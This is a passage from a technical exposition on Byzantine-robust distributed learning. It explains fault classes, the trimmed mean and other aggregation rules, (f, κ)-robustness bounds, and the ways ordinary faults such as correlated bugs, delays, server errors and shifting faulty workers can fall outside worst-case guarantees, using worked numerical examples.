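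P(works) = P(works, given the assumption) × P(the assumption holds) + ε,

where ε stands for the cases in which the assumption fails and the system works anyway. A perfect proof makes the first factor 1. It does nothing for the second, so coverage puts a ceiling on how dependable the system can be, apart from luck.

If one assumption implies another, the second has at least as much coverage, meaning it is at least as likely to be true. The assumption that faulty machines stop implies the Byzantine assumption that they may do anything. The Byzantine assumption is always true, which is the model's main attraction. But Powell's list of assumptions for a typical system also includes limits on the number of faulty machines and on message delays, and these can still fail under the Byzantine model.

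Powell also warns that a permissive assumption does not necessarily make a system more dependable, because it requires more machines, and more machines have more faults. Tolerating k crashes takes only k + 1 machines, while agreement requires 3k + 1 when faults are arbitrary.

In his example, units fail once in five years on average and a mission lasts ten hours. A single unit has about one chance in 4,400 of failing during the mission. A two-unit system that tolerates one crash fails when both units fail, which happens about once in 19 million missions. A four-unit system that tolerates one arbitrary fault fails when any two units fail, which happens about once in 3.2 million missions. If every failure is a crash, the more cautious four-unit design is about six times more likely to fail.

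The comparison changes quickly when some failures are not crashes. If 1% are something else, the pair of units fails about once in 216,000 missions, because one such failure is enough to make the pair fail, and the four-unit design is about 15 times safer. The two designs are equally safe when about one failure in 1,750 is not a crash. A designer who relies on failures being crashes therefore needs to know the fraction that are not rather accurately, and that fraction is usually hard to measure.

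Engineers can also design a system so that the narrower assumption holds. Powell describes GUARDS, a computer architecture for space, railway and nuclear propulsion systems. Its four-unit and three-unit configurations are designed for arbitrary faults, and the three-unit one adds a simple signature to messages. The two-unit configuration is designed only for crashes, so each unit checks itself and stops when it detects a fault.

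In distributed learning, the number of workers is usually set by how much computing the job needs, so protecting against more faulty workers generally means accepting a noisier gradient rather than adding machines. One robust rule, the trimmed mean, discards the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If each of seven workers independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, then f = 1 is too low about once in 500 cases, and f = 3 about once in three million. But the server averages five values with f = 1, while it keeps only one with f = 3.

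### Defences that need a secret

Some defences give the adversary less knowledge than Chen and colleagues do. In *MixTailor*, Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) note that known attacks can defeat well-known robust rules when the attacker tailors them to the rule. To do this, the attacker must know the rule and look for messages that turn the server's output into −λg, where g is the output without an attack and λ is as large as possible. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker will never learn the rule.

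Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues therefore have the server keep a pool of robust rules and draw one at random each round, after the messages have arrived. The attacker may know the pool and every honest gradient, but not which rule the server will draw. If an attack defeats only one of four rules, it succeeds in about a quarter of the rounds. They report accuracy within 2% of an "omniscient" model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

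Chen and colleagues' adversary would know which rule the server had drawn and could tailor its messages to it, so against this adversary the mixture is only as good as its weakest rule. They use the same reasoning to reject a server that averages a random subset of the gradients, although that defence would fail even against an adversary that did not know which gradients were drawn. If the server averages three of seven messages each round, the chance that it avoids a particular worker for ten rounds running is 0.4%, and one huge number from that worker is enough to ruin the average.

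How much this matters depends on whether the server can keep its random draws secret. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues call a secure source of randomness a mild assumption, common in cryptography. That is reasonable, since every model with a single trusted server already relies on that server. A secret draw is also much easier to protect than a secret rule, because the server makes a new draw every round. Still, it is one more assumption, and a predictable random number generator would break it without anyone noticing.

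Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues note that a rule immune to tailored attacks automatically protects against untargeted and random ones, so it also covers a defective chip, which does not guess the draw.

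## Why does protection against the worst case cover weaker malfunctions?

A defective chip's errors are not deliberate, but a Byzantine worker could send the same numbers. A training method that withstands everything a Byzantine worker can send therefore also withstands the chip's errors. This argument requires that milder faults be special cases of Byzantine behavior and that the guarantee hold for every Byzantine behavior.

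### Faults ordered by what they allow

Fault-tolerance researchers sort faults into classes by what the faulty machine may do. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993), a survey of how processors reach agreement despite faults, describes a series of classes, each containing the narrower ones. Five of them matter for a worker that sends gradients to a server.

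| Class | What a faulty worker may do | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | stop for good | nothing in any later round |
| Omission | also skip single messages | nothing in some rounds |
| Timing | also answer too early or too late | a stale gradient, or nothing |
| Incorrect computation | also return a wrong result | wrong numbers |
| Byzantine | anything at all | any numbers, or nothing |

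A crash is an omission fault in which a machine sends no later messages, and an omission is a timing fault in which the message never arrives. A result can be wrong in its timing as well as its value, so incorrect computations include timing faults. The Byzantine class contains every fault possible in the system, and Barborak and colleagues call it the "universal fault set". They also list fail-stop faults, where a machine warns the others that it has stopped, and authenticated Byzantine faults, where a machine may do anything except alter a signed message without detection.

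A machine that computes incorrectly sends the same wrong result to everyone, whereas a Byzantine machine can send different results to different receivers. This difference disappears when a single trusted server receives all the results. A miscalculating chip and a Byzantine worker can then send the same lists of numbers, but only the Byzantine worker can choose its list using knowledge of the other workers' lists.

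Here, a weaker malfunction is one that allows fewer behaviors. Security researchers likewise call the Byzantine adversary stronger. Barborak and colleagues instead call crashes a "stronger" class than Byzantine faults, because assuming that machines only crash is the stronger assumption.

Other lists differ in detail but keep the same order. *The power of the adversary* (2019), a post on the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, puts passive corruption before crash, omission and Byzantine faults. A passively corrupted machine follows the procedure but lets the adversary see what it knows, so in training it would send an honest gradient. *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) presents a family of protocols for delivering messages to every working processor, each tolerating a more general class of faults than the one before.

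### The inclusion argument

Let B be the set of all combinations of messages that f Byzantine workers could send in a round. For each combination b, let err(b) be the distance between the server's output and the honest workers' average. A worst-case guarantee is a number e such that

err(b) ≤ e for every b in B.

Let A be a subset of B, such as the combinations that f crashes can produce. Any a in A is also in B, so err(a) ≤ e.

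As in the comparison of stronger and weaker adversaries, everything else stays fixed. The proof does not refer to anyone's intentions. The adversary stands for the maximum of err(b), since an attacker who knew everything and wanted to do harm would pick the combination with the largest error. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (Beaver, 1990) calls reliability and security "two sides of the same coin" because a reliable system should survive the worst possible failure, which is best thought of as an attack.

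Défago, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2016), in *Fault and Byzantine Tolerant Self-stabilizing Mobile Robots Gathering*, use the same reasoning for a group of robots that must all meet at one point. An algorithm that is correct under a scheduler that allows many possible executions is also correct under one that allows only some of them. They also note that a Byzantine robot can stop, so the Byzantine model strictly generalizes the crash model.

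Impossibility results carry over in the opposite direction. If no method can cope with crashes, none can cope with Byzantine faults, but a problem that is impossible with Byzantine faults may be solvable with crashes. Défago and colleagues cite earlier work on the robots showing that if one robot crashes, the others can still meet, but if one is Byzantine, no deterministic algorithm works. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crash Omission Byzantine* (2021) gives the example that tolerating t crashes takes at least t + 1 rounds of messages, a lower bound that also applies to Byzantine faults. Lamport and colleagues' method would therefore need its m + 1 rounds even if the faulty generals could only crash.

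### Seven workers, two of them faulty

In an example with seven workers and f = 2, the five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The server computes the trimmed mean by dropping the two highest and two lowest of the seven values and averaging the remaining three.

| The two faulty workers send | The server keeps | Trimmed mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, because both crashed; the server reads 0 and 0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
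| −1 (a flipped sign) and 1,000,000 (a flipped bit) | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | about 142,858 |
| 1.3 and 1.3 (stale gradients) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| −10 million and −10 million (an attack) | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | about −2.86 million |

All the trimmed means lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and no other pair of messages could produce a value outside that range, because the trimmed mean never decreases when an input rises. If one of seven numbers goes up, the third, fourth and fifth smallest cannot go down, so their average cannot go down.

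The output is therefore lowest when both faulty values are as low as possible. The server then drops both and keeps 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.9. When both are as high as possible, it keeps 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.1. The error is at most 0.1 for every pair of messages, so the same bound holds for crashes, flipped bits, stale gradients and any other fault in two workers. With a step size of 0.1, a parameter at 5.00 would move to between 4.89 and 4.91, whereas the honest average would move it to 4.90. With the plain average, the flipped bit would send it to about −14,281.

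In this example, two machines that lose power do as much harm as the worst-case adversary, two attackers who coordinate and see every gradient. The missing replies count as 0, which is below all the honest gradients, and any value of 0.8 or less has the same effect as −10 million. If the honest gradients were −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the two zeros would cause no error.

The stale gradients also reach the limit, although 1.3 is barely outside the honest range. The plain average is slightly closer to 1.0 in that case, which suggests that the best rule for the worst case may not be the best for mild faults.

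The same reasoning works for any n and f. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that every value left after trimming lies within the honest range. If a faulty value is higher than every honest one, it is among the f highest values, so the server drops it. The result therefore holds however large the faulty values are.

*Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) bounds the trimmed mean's error by 3f/(n − 2f) times the largest distance between an honest value and the honest average. For the seven workers this bound is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is loose because the largest possible error is 0.1. The bound holds with certainty for every message, even if the adversary chooses it after seeing all the others.

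### Random faults and mixtures

Real faults are often intermittent. A worn chip may work correctly most of the time and go wrong at random, so it does not correspond to a single combination b. Suppose it produces each combination b with probability p(b). Its expected error is

Σ p(b) · err(b) ≤ Σ p(b) · e = e,

because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The bound also holds in every single round, and not merely on average. Nobody needs to know the probabilities, which may even depend on the honest gradients or the temperature of the chip.

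For example, suppose each of the two faulty workers sends the correct value 1.0 with probability 90% and flips its sign with probability 10%.

- With probability 81%, neither sign flips and the trimmed mean is 1.0.
- With probability 18%, one sign flips and the trimmed mean is about 0.97.
- With probability 1%, both signs flip and the trimmed mean is 0.9.

The expected error is about 0.007, and the largest is 0.1.

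Mixtures of faults need no extra proof, because B contains every combination of messages from the faulty workers. For example, if one faulty worker crashes and the other flips a bit, their values are 0 and 1,000,000, and the trimmed mean is 1.0. Separate guarantees for two crashes and for two flipped bits would not cover this case. The faulty workers may also differ from round to round, and a worker may crash, come back and then miscalculate. The guarantee holds as long as no round has more than f faulty workers, so it would not cover a third faulty worker in this example.

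### A guarantee for all possible inputs

The limit of 0.1 applies only to those five honest values. Honest workers whose data differ more will send more varied gradients, and a useful guarantee has to allow for that. The definition that researchers now commonly use comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

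for all lists of numbers x₁ to xₙ and for every set S of n − f workers. Here x̄_S is the average of the lists in S, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squares. The left side is the squared error. The right side is κ, the robustness coefficient, times the spread of the gradients in S, which is their average squared distance from their own average.

S is the set of honest workers. The server cannot identify them, so the inequality must hold for every possible S. With seven workers and f = 2, there are 21 such sets of five. The definition puts no condition on the f messages outside S, so it covers every possible fault.

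In the example, the squared distances from 1.0 are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, so the spread is 0.02. The largest possible squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, half of the spread. The allowed error grows in proportion to the disagreement among the honest gradients, so it would double if they were twice as far apart. If n − f workers sent identical gradients, the rule would have to return exactly that gradient.

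The guarantee also covers fewer than f faults, although S has exactly n − f members. Suppose only one of the seven workers is faulty. The inequality then holds for each of the six possible groups of five honest workers. The average of the six group averages is the average of all six honest workers, and the average spread within the groups is slightly smaller than the spread of all six. Averaging the six inequalities therefore gives the same bound, with the same κ, for that overall average.

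A real gradient has millions of entries, and the server computes the trimmed mean for each entry separately. Allouah and colleagues show that if the inequality holds for single numbers, it holds for whole gradients with the same κ. Squared length is a sum over the entries, so adding up the inequalities for each entry gives the inequality for the whole gradient.

### The smallest possible coefficient

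A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 7 also satisfies it with κ = 70, so a published κ may overstate the error that a rule allows. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define an optimal coefficient, κ*, as the largest ratio of squared error to honest spread over all inputs and all possible honest sets:

κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / ((1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²).

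This is the smallest κ for which the guarantee holds. For the plain average it is infinite, because one faulty message can move the output arbitrarily far without changing the spread of the honest messages.

No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues give the full proof, which uses one set of messages that can be explained in two ways. Suppose five of the seven workers send 0 and two send 1.

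- If the two workers that sent 1 are faulty, the honest workers agree exactly. Their spread is zero, so the server must output exactly 0.
- If two of the workers that sent 0 are faulty, the honest workers sent 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.4 and their spread is 0.24. An output of 0 has a squared error of 0.16, which is two thirds of the spread.

Like Lieutenant 1, the server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same output. For n = 7 and f = 2, any robust rule therefore has a κ* of at least f/(n − 2f) = 2/3. With n still 7, this lower bound is 0.2 for f = 1 and 3 for f = 3, so it rises steeply as the number of faulty workers approaches half the total.

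The guarantee is impossible once half the workers are Byzantine. As with the six workers split three against three, either group could be the honest one, and no single output satisfies the inequality for both. So f must be below n/2.

The floor is an impossibility result for arbitrary messages, so it does not apply to a server that knows the only faults are crashes. Such a server could average the five replies it received and get exactly 1.0.

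### The trimmed mean reaches the floor

Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean is robust with κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)), and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) repeats this value. For seven workers and f = 2 it is 6.67, ten times the floor. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the trimmed mean as "order-optimal", meaning it matches the floor up to a constant factor. Bareilles and colleagues leave its exact κ* as an open problem. It is exactly f/(n − 2f), which follows from the fact that the trimmed mean never decreases when an input rises.

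1. Whatever the faulty workers send, the output is at most the average of the n − 2f highest honest values. In the example these are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.
2. Measure each honest value by its deviation from the honest average, and let s be the sum of the deviations of those n − 2f highest values. All the honest deviations add up to zero, so those of the other f honest values add up to −s.
3. If k numbers add up to s, their squares add up to at least s²/k. The squared deviations of all n − f honest values therefore add up to at least s²/(n − 2f) + s²/f. Dividing by n − f shows that the spread is at least s²/(f(n − 2f)).
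4. If the output is above the honest average, the error is at most s/(n − 2f). Its square is f/(n − 2f) times the smallest possible spread from step 3.

The same steps, applied to the lowest values, handle outputs below the honest average. So κ* is at most f/(n − 2f), and since no rule can have a smaller κ, κ* equals f/(n − 2f). In the example, this guarantees an error of at most √(0.667 × 0.02) ≈ 0.115, close to the true maximum of 0.1. Allouah and colleagues' value of κ gives a bound of 0.37.

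A similar calculation gives κ* = 1.5 for the median of seven values. Bareilles and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on κ* for Krum and for MultiKrum, which averages several of the messages with the best Krum scores. They score each message by its distance to the n − f nearest messages, including itself, which is a slightly larger group than the original Krum uses. For seven workers and f = 2, the limits are as follows.

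| Aggregation rule | κ* |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.67 |
| Median | 1.5 |
| Krum | between 1.5 and 9.7 |
| MultiKrum, averaging five messages | between 2.7 and 7.1 |
| Plain average | infinite |

These numbers rank the rules only by their worst case. They do not show which rule has the smallest error in an ordinary round.

### From one round to a whole training run

A small error in each round could still add up over thousands of rounds, so the guarantee has to extend to the trained model. Allouah and colleagues prove that it does, for honest workers that compute gradients on all their data. They assume that the cost function is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate L, and that the honest spread never exceeds some number G². After T rounds with a step size of 1/L, the server returns the parameters at which the aggregated gradient was smallest. At those parameters,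 the gradient g of the honest workers' average cost satisfies

‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (C₀ − C*)/T,

where C₀ is the cost at the start and C* is the lowest possible cost. The last term shrinks toward zero as training continues, and 4κG² remains. With κ = 2/3 and a spread that never exceeds 0.02, the remaining gradient is at most about 0.23, compared with 1.0 in the example round. If all honest workers had identical data, G would be zero and the training could get as close as desired to a point where the gradient vanishes.

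*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* explains why this analysis does not depend on the cause of the fault. An (f, κ)-robust rule gives the server a gradient with a known limit on its error, so the server can use existing theorems on gradient descent with inexact gradients, which do not involve workers or faults.

That paper also allows the honest spread to grow with the gradient, up to G² + B²‖g‖², where B measures how fast it grows. This is more realistic when workers have different data, but it lowers the number of faults any method can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that f/n must then be below 1/(2 + B²). If B = 1, fewer than a third of the workers may be faulty, so the limit for seven workers drops from three to two.

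The inclusion argument applies to whole training runs as well as to single rounds. For example, worker 3 might crash in round 40 and worker 6 might begin to flip bits in round 900. Two Byzantine workers could have sent exactly the same messages, so if f is small enough for the training bound to hold, the bound on the final gradient covers this run too.

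## When does a weaker malfunction escape the guarantee?

A malfunction can be milder than anything an attacker would choose and still fall outside the guarantee. The proof assumes that at most f workers are faulty, messages arrive on time, the server works, and the honest workers' average is a good update to follow. Ordinary faults can violate each of these assumptions.

### More faults than f

Suppose three of the seven workers fail, although the engineer set f = 2. The four honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 0.95.

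| The three faulty workers | Trimmed mean (f = 2) | Median (f = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| crash, and the server reads 0 three times | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| send 1,000,000 each | about 333,334 | 1.1 |

After three crashes, the trimmed mean still has the right sign, but its error of 0.38 is larger than the range of the honest values. After three corrupted values, the parameter jumps from 5.00 to about −33,328. The median tolerates both cases but would fail with a fourth faulty worker.

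How often this happens depends on whether workers fail independently. If each worker fails independently in 1% of rounds, three or more of the seven fail together about once in 29,000 rounds. If each still fails in 1% of rounds, but a tenth of those failures come from a shared software bug that hits all seven at once, three or more fail together about once in 980 rounds. In nearly all of those rounds every worker fails, so no choice of f would help.

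The proof covers any two faulty workers, whatever made them fail, so it doesn't need independent failures. Independence matters when an engineer estimates how many workers will fail. Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring, in *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models*, argue that "at most t of n" models implicitly assume independent failures. Identical servers are vulnerable to the same attacks, and workers in a data centre usually run the same training software, so they share its bugs too.

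Ethereum, a blockchain, shows how a mild shared fault can stop a system designed to tolerate Byzantine ones. It can finalize new blocks only if two thirds of its participants, called validators, vote on the state of the chain. In May 2023 about 60% simultaneously failed to vote, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Researchers Remain Mystified After Blockchain Briefly Fails To Finalize*, and finalization stopped. Two of the programs that validators run, Prysm and Teku, had trouble with votes about old blocks. Another program, Lighthouse, already ignored such votes and kept working. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* reports that observers largely credited this diversity of programs for the network's recovery without manual intervention. eth2book's *Technical Overview*, a guide to Ethereum, puts the safe limit for any single program at one third of the validators.

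Diverse software reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) explains that two separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose each program fails on a tenth of the hardest 1% of inputs and on no others. Each then fails once in 1,000 inputs, but both fail together once in 10,000, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) raises the same concern about language models that check infrastructure decisions by vote, since even models from different families may have learned from the same sources.

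A more precise repair replaces the number f with a list of the sets of machines that may fail together. In an example from Warns and colleagues, any one of four processors may crash, or processors 1 and 2 may crash together. With a suitable crash detector, the four can still reach agreement, but they could not if any two might crash.

A similar idea could work for the seven workers. Suppose workers 1 to 3 run one version of the software, workers 4 and 5 another, and workers 6 and 7 a third. The server averages each group and takes the median of the three averages. If all three workers in the first group send 1,000,000, the second group sends 0.8 and 1.1, and the third sends 0.9 and 1.0, the median is 0.95. But if one worker in each of two groups sends 1,000,000, the result is about 333,334 or more, whereas the trimmed mean would have handled both bad values. Grouping therefore helps only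 if the engineer knows which workers are likely to fail together.

*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Giridharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the fixed f with each machine's failure probability over time, for systems that must reach agreement. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic instead of certain.

### When everyone has a reason to cheat

Sometimes every participant has the same motive to deviate. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, studied services such as shared backup, where people store copies of one another's files. Each of them could save disk space by quietly deleting other people's files. The Byzantine model counts every such participant as faulty, and Aiyer and colleagues call its limit on the number of faults "not tenable" in this situation. Their Byzantine-altruistic-rational (BAR) model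 has three kinds of participant:

- Byzantine participants may do anything, for any reason.
- Altruistic participants follow the procedure even when cheating would pay.
- Rational participants deviate only if they gain by it.

Up to (n − 2)/3 participants may be Byzantine, and all the others may be rational, so the design has to make honesty their best choice. For example, a participant signs a promise to store a file. If it later returns the wrong data under its signature, the two messages prove that it cheated, and the others can punish it. Participants also refuse to serve anyone who doesn't send an expected message, and give extra work to those who answer late. In the prototype, a user could back up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and recover the data even if three machines failed.

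This repair assumes that a trusted authority controls who joins, that the designer knows what rational participants want, and that those participants do not collude. Aiyer and colleagues count colluding participants as Byzantine.

In paid training, all seven workers might compute on half the data they should, or resend old gradients to save electricity. Proving this is harder than proving that someone lost a file, because a gradient from too little data looks like any other noisy gradient. The spot checks in the *Covenant-72B* run partly address this problem. The closest counterpart to BAR in machine learning is research on the "game of coding", which models the adversary as rational. *VISTA* (2026), on decentralized learning where adversaries dominate, cites three papers from this research.

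### Slow or dead?

Lamport and colleagues' methods assume that a receiver can detect a missing message (their assumption A3). In practice the receiver uses a time-out, which requires a maximum time μ for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that never differ by more than τ. If the sender should start at time T, the receiver can stop waiting when its own clock reads T + μ + τ. With μ = 200 milliseconds and τ = 50 milliseconds, that is 250 milliseconds after T.

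Lamport and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that if messages can travel arbitrarily fast, the Byzantine generals problem has no solution without synchronized clocks or something equivalent. This holds even if message delay has an upper limit and the traitors can do nothing worse than fail to send messages.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved a similar result for a single crash. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and the working processes must settle on the same value. The network eventually delivers every message exactly once. But the processes have no clocks, message delays have no limit, and one process may stop without warning. They proved that under any protocol, the processes might never decide. The proof has three steps:

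1. Some starting state must leave both outcomes open. Suppose instead that the inputs always fixed the outcome. Changing the inputs one at a time would eventually lead to two starting states that differ in one process's input but have opposite outcomes. If that process crashed at once, the others could not tell the two states apart, so they would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.
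2. From any open state, the network can delay any waiting message until a moment when delivering it leaves the outcome open. Otherwise the outcome would at some point depend on a single step by one process. If that process stopped just then, the others could never learn which step it had taken.
3. The network can do this again and again. It eventually delivers every message, but nobody ever decides.

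No process crashes in this endless run. The protocol fails because it must allow for a crash that it cannot distinguish from a delay.

This is consistent with the inclusion argument. A method that tolerates Byzantine workers in synchronized rounds also tolerates crashes there, but the proof does not apply when delays are unlimited. Fischer and colleagues note that agreement is still possible in practice with better assumptions about timing, or if the processes only have to finish with probability 1. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) collects the known limits. Under partial synchrony, where message delays eventually become bounded, seven machines can reach agreement despite at most two Byzantine faults or three crashes. Under full synchrony, they can tolerate up to three Byzantine faults, if messages are signed, or six crashes.

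A single training server does not have to reach agreement with anyone, but it still cannot tell a crashed worker from a slow one. If it sets a deadline, honest workers that miss it count toward f. If network congestion delayed three honest workers past the deadline, the server would again read three zeros and compute 0.57.

The server could instead continue as soon as it has n − f messages, since the other f might never arrive. With seven workers and f = 2, it would wait for five messages, at most two of them Byzantine. With f = 3, three of its four messages could be Byzantine. This rule lowers the limit on f from n/2 to n/3, and the data of slow honest workers may rarely count.

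Many systems avoid waiting by training asynchronously, so that the server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives. Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, point out that the number of Byzantine workers then matters less than the number of Byzantine updates. If two faulty workers send ten updates each while five honest workers send three each, 29% of the workers are faulty but they send 57% of the updates.

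Dahan and Levy address this by weighting each worker by the number of updates it has sent. In a weighted median, for example, a worker with six updates counts as much as two workers with three each. This makes better use of fast honest workers, but the guarantee still does not cover the example, because the method requires Byzantine updates to stay below half of the total at all times. It also requires every worker's longest delay to be at most a fixed multiple of its shortest. Their convergence proof covers only convex costs, which have no misleading local minima, and assumes that workers sample the same data.

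### Faults outside the workers

The inclusion argument covers only messages from the workers, so a server fault can do unlimited damage even when f is zero. If a flipped bit on the server turns an output of 0.9 into −0.9, the parameter moves in the wrong direction even though all seven workers functioned correctly.

A trusted server can also spread a fault to the workers. Warns and colleagues describe clients that download and run code from a server. An intruder who takes over the server can easily take over the clients too, but breaking into one client does not give access to the server.

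One fix is to replicate the server, as El Mhamdi and colleagues do, but the system must once again handle workers that send different messages to different receivers. Replication gives little protection against a bug in the aggregation code if all the copies run the same program.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest another approach for systems that can fall back to a safe state, such as a nuclear reactor that shuts down. They pair a complex program, which will sometimes fail, with one simple enough that it might have no faults. If the complex program fails with probability p on a given demand, and the simple one is imperfect with probability q, both fail on that demand with probability at most p·q. A training server could use a few lines of code to reject any update above a fixed size and skip the round. If the main code fails once in 1,000 rounds and the check has a 1% chance of containing a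 fault, the chance that an oversized update gets through in a given round is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound is reliable only if the estimates of p and q are. The check would miss the flipped sign, because −0.9 is a normal size.

Network faults are easier to fit into the model. Lamport and colleagues treat a broken line between two processors as a failure of one of them, so it counts toward the limit, and several broken lines at the same processor count as one failure. But a failed switch that serves three workers can use up three of the allowed faults at once. The receiver must also know who sent each message, or one faulty machine could pose as several workers. Signatures prevent this if the operator knows the participants. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, recommend registering all participants in advance, possibly with identification.

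### Faults that move from worker to worker

The training bound in the previous section holds even if the faulty workers change from round to round, but it assumes that honest workers compute gradients on all their data. Workers usually compute on samples, and the resulting noise makes faulty messages harder to distinguish from honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if a rule uses only the current round's messages, Byzantine workers can keep training away from the best parameters forever. The proof requires dozens of Byzantine workers for a run of 10,000 rounds.

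The usual remedy is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients. With a momentum parameter of 0.9, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest gradient. Averaging reduces the noise in honest workers' gradients and exposes a worker that pushes in the same wrong direction every round. But this remedy requires the same workers to be faulty throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can converge if a different subset of workers may be Byzantine in every round.

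Occasional miscalculations can also escape the guarantee when workers send running averages of their gradients. Suppose worker 3's chip produces a gradient of 1,000,000 in round 40, worker 5's does so in round 60 and worker 6's in round 80, and the chips otherwise work perfectly. No round has more than one miscalculation, but in round 80 the three workers' running averages are about 1,500, 12,200 and 100,000. If the other four averages are near 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the trimmed mean with f = 2 is about 490. Under the model, a worker with a corrupted average is faulty, so three workers were faulty in round 80, which an operator who counted only miscalculations would have missed.

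*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) presents DynaBRO, a method that does not rely on a long history of gradients. Workers compute a random number of gradients each round, occasionally a large number, and the server uses the large batches to correct the error in the small ones. A filter discards suspiciously large corrections. The convergence proof still holds when workers switch between honest and faulty from one round to the next. Switches in the middle of a round are harmless, up to logarithmic factors, if they occur in no more than about √T of the T rounds, or roughly 100 out of 10,000. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds with such switches.

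Dorfman and colleagues ran an experiment with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine at any time, and redrew the Byzantine group at regular intervals. The Byzantine workers flipped the signs of their gradients, and the server combined the gradients with the trimmed mean. Momentum with a parameter of 0.99, which averages over about 100 rounds, failed when the group changed every 100 rounds. Momentum with a parameter of 0.9 still worked when the group changed every 20 rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable throughout.

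In another test, each of 25 workers had a 1% chance per round of turning Byzantine for ten rounds. Momentum of 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO, but clearly worse when the faults lasted longer or came more often. So DynaBRO, the more complex method, is not always worthwhile for short, rare faults. It also assumes that all workers have the same data, and Dorfman and colleagues say that applying it directly when workers have different data gives suboptimal bounds.

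In federated learning, the server samples only some of the workers each round, so the group changes. Suppose 20 of 100 phones are faulty and the server picks ten at random. In about 2.5% of rounds, at least five of the ten are faulty, and no rule that sees only those ten messages can tolerate that many. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, show how such risks accumulate. If the chance of a bad round is P, the chance of at least one in W independent rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^W, which here is about 92% after 100 rounds. They stress that a bad round does not necessarily ruin the model.

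Unequal availability makes this worse. If the 20 faulty phones are always online and the 80 honest ones only a quarter of the time, half of the available phones are faulty on average. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server skip or delay rounds with too few participants and limit the weight of workers that participate unusually often.

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), the server stores the latest momentum from every worker and aggregates all of them in each round, including those from workers it did not sample. The faulty workers' share of the aggregated messages therefore stays equal to their share of all workers, which was 20% in the paper's experiments. With 10% participation, this method had the best accuracy in those experiments, while existing methods failed. The server has to store one full-length momentum vector per worker.

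### When the honest average is wrong

Even a perfect aggregation rule recovers only the honest workers' average. If the same preparation code inverts every worker's images, all seven gradients are wrong in the same way, and so is their trimmed mean. The guarantee would cover the fault if it affected only two workers.

No aggregation rule can repair an error that all the workers share, because their messages contain nothing to contradict it. The server needs independent evidence, such as a small trusted data set. Dahan and Levy mention two asynchronous methods that use such a data set, but they consider the need for one an obstacle in practice.

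The opposite problem arises when an honest worker has unusual data. Suppose all seven workers are honest. Five send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the other two, hospitals with rare patients, each send −3. The honest average is −0.14, but the trimmed mean with f = 2 drops both hospitals' values and returns 0.9, so the model moves in the wrong direction for the group as a whole. The guarantee still holds, but it is too weak to be useful here because the honest values are so far apart that it allows an error of up to about 1.48.

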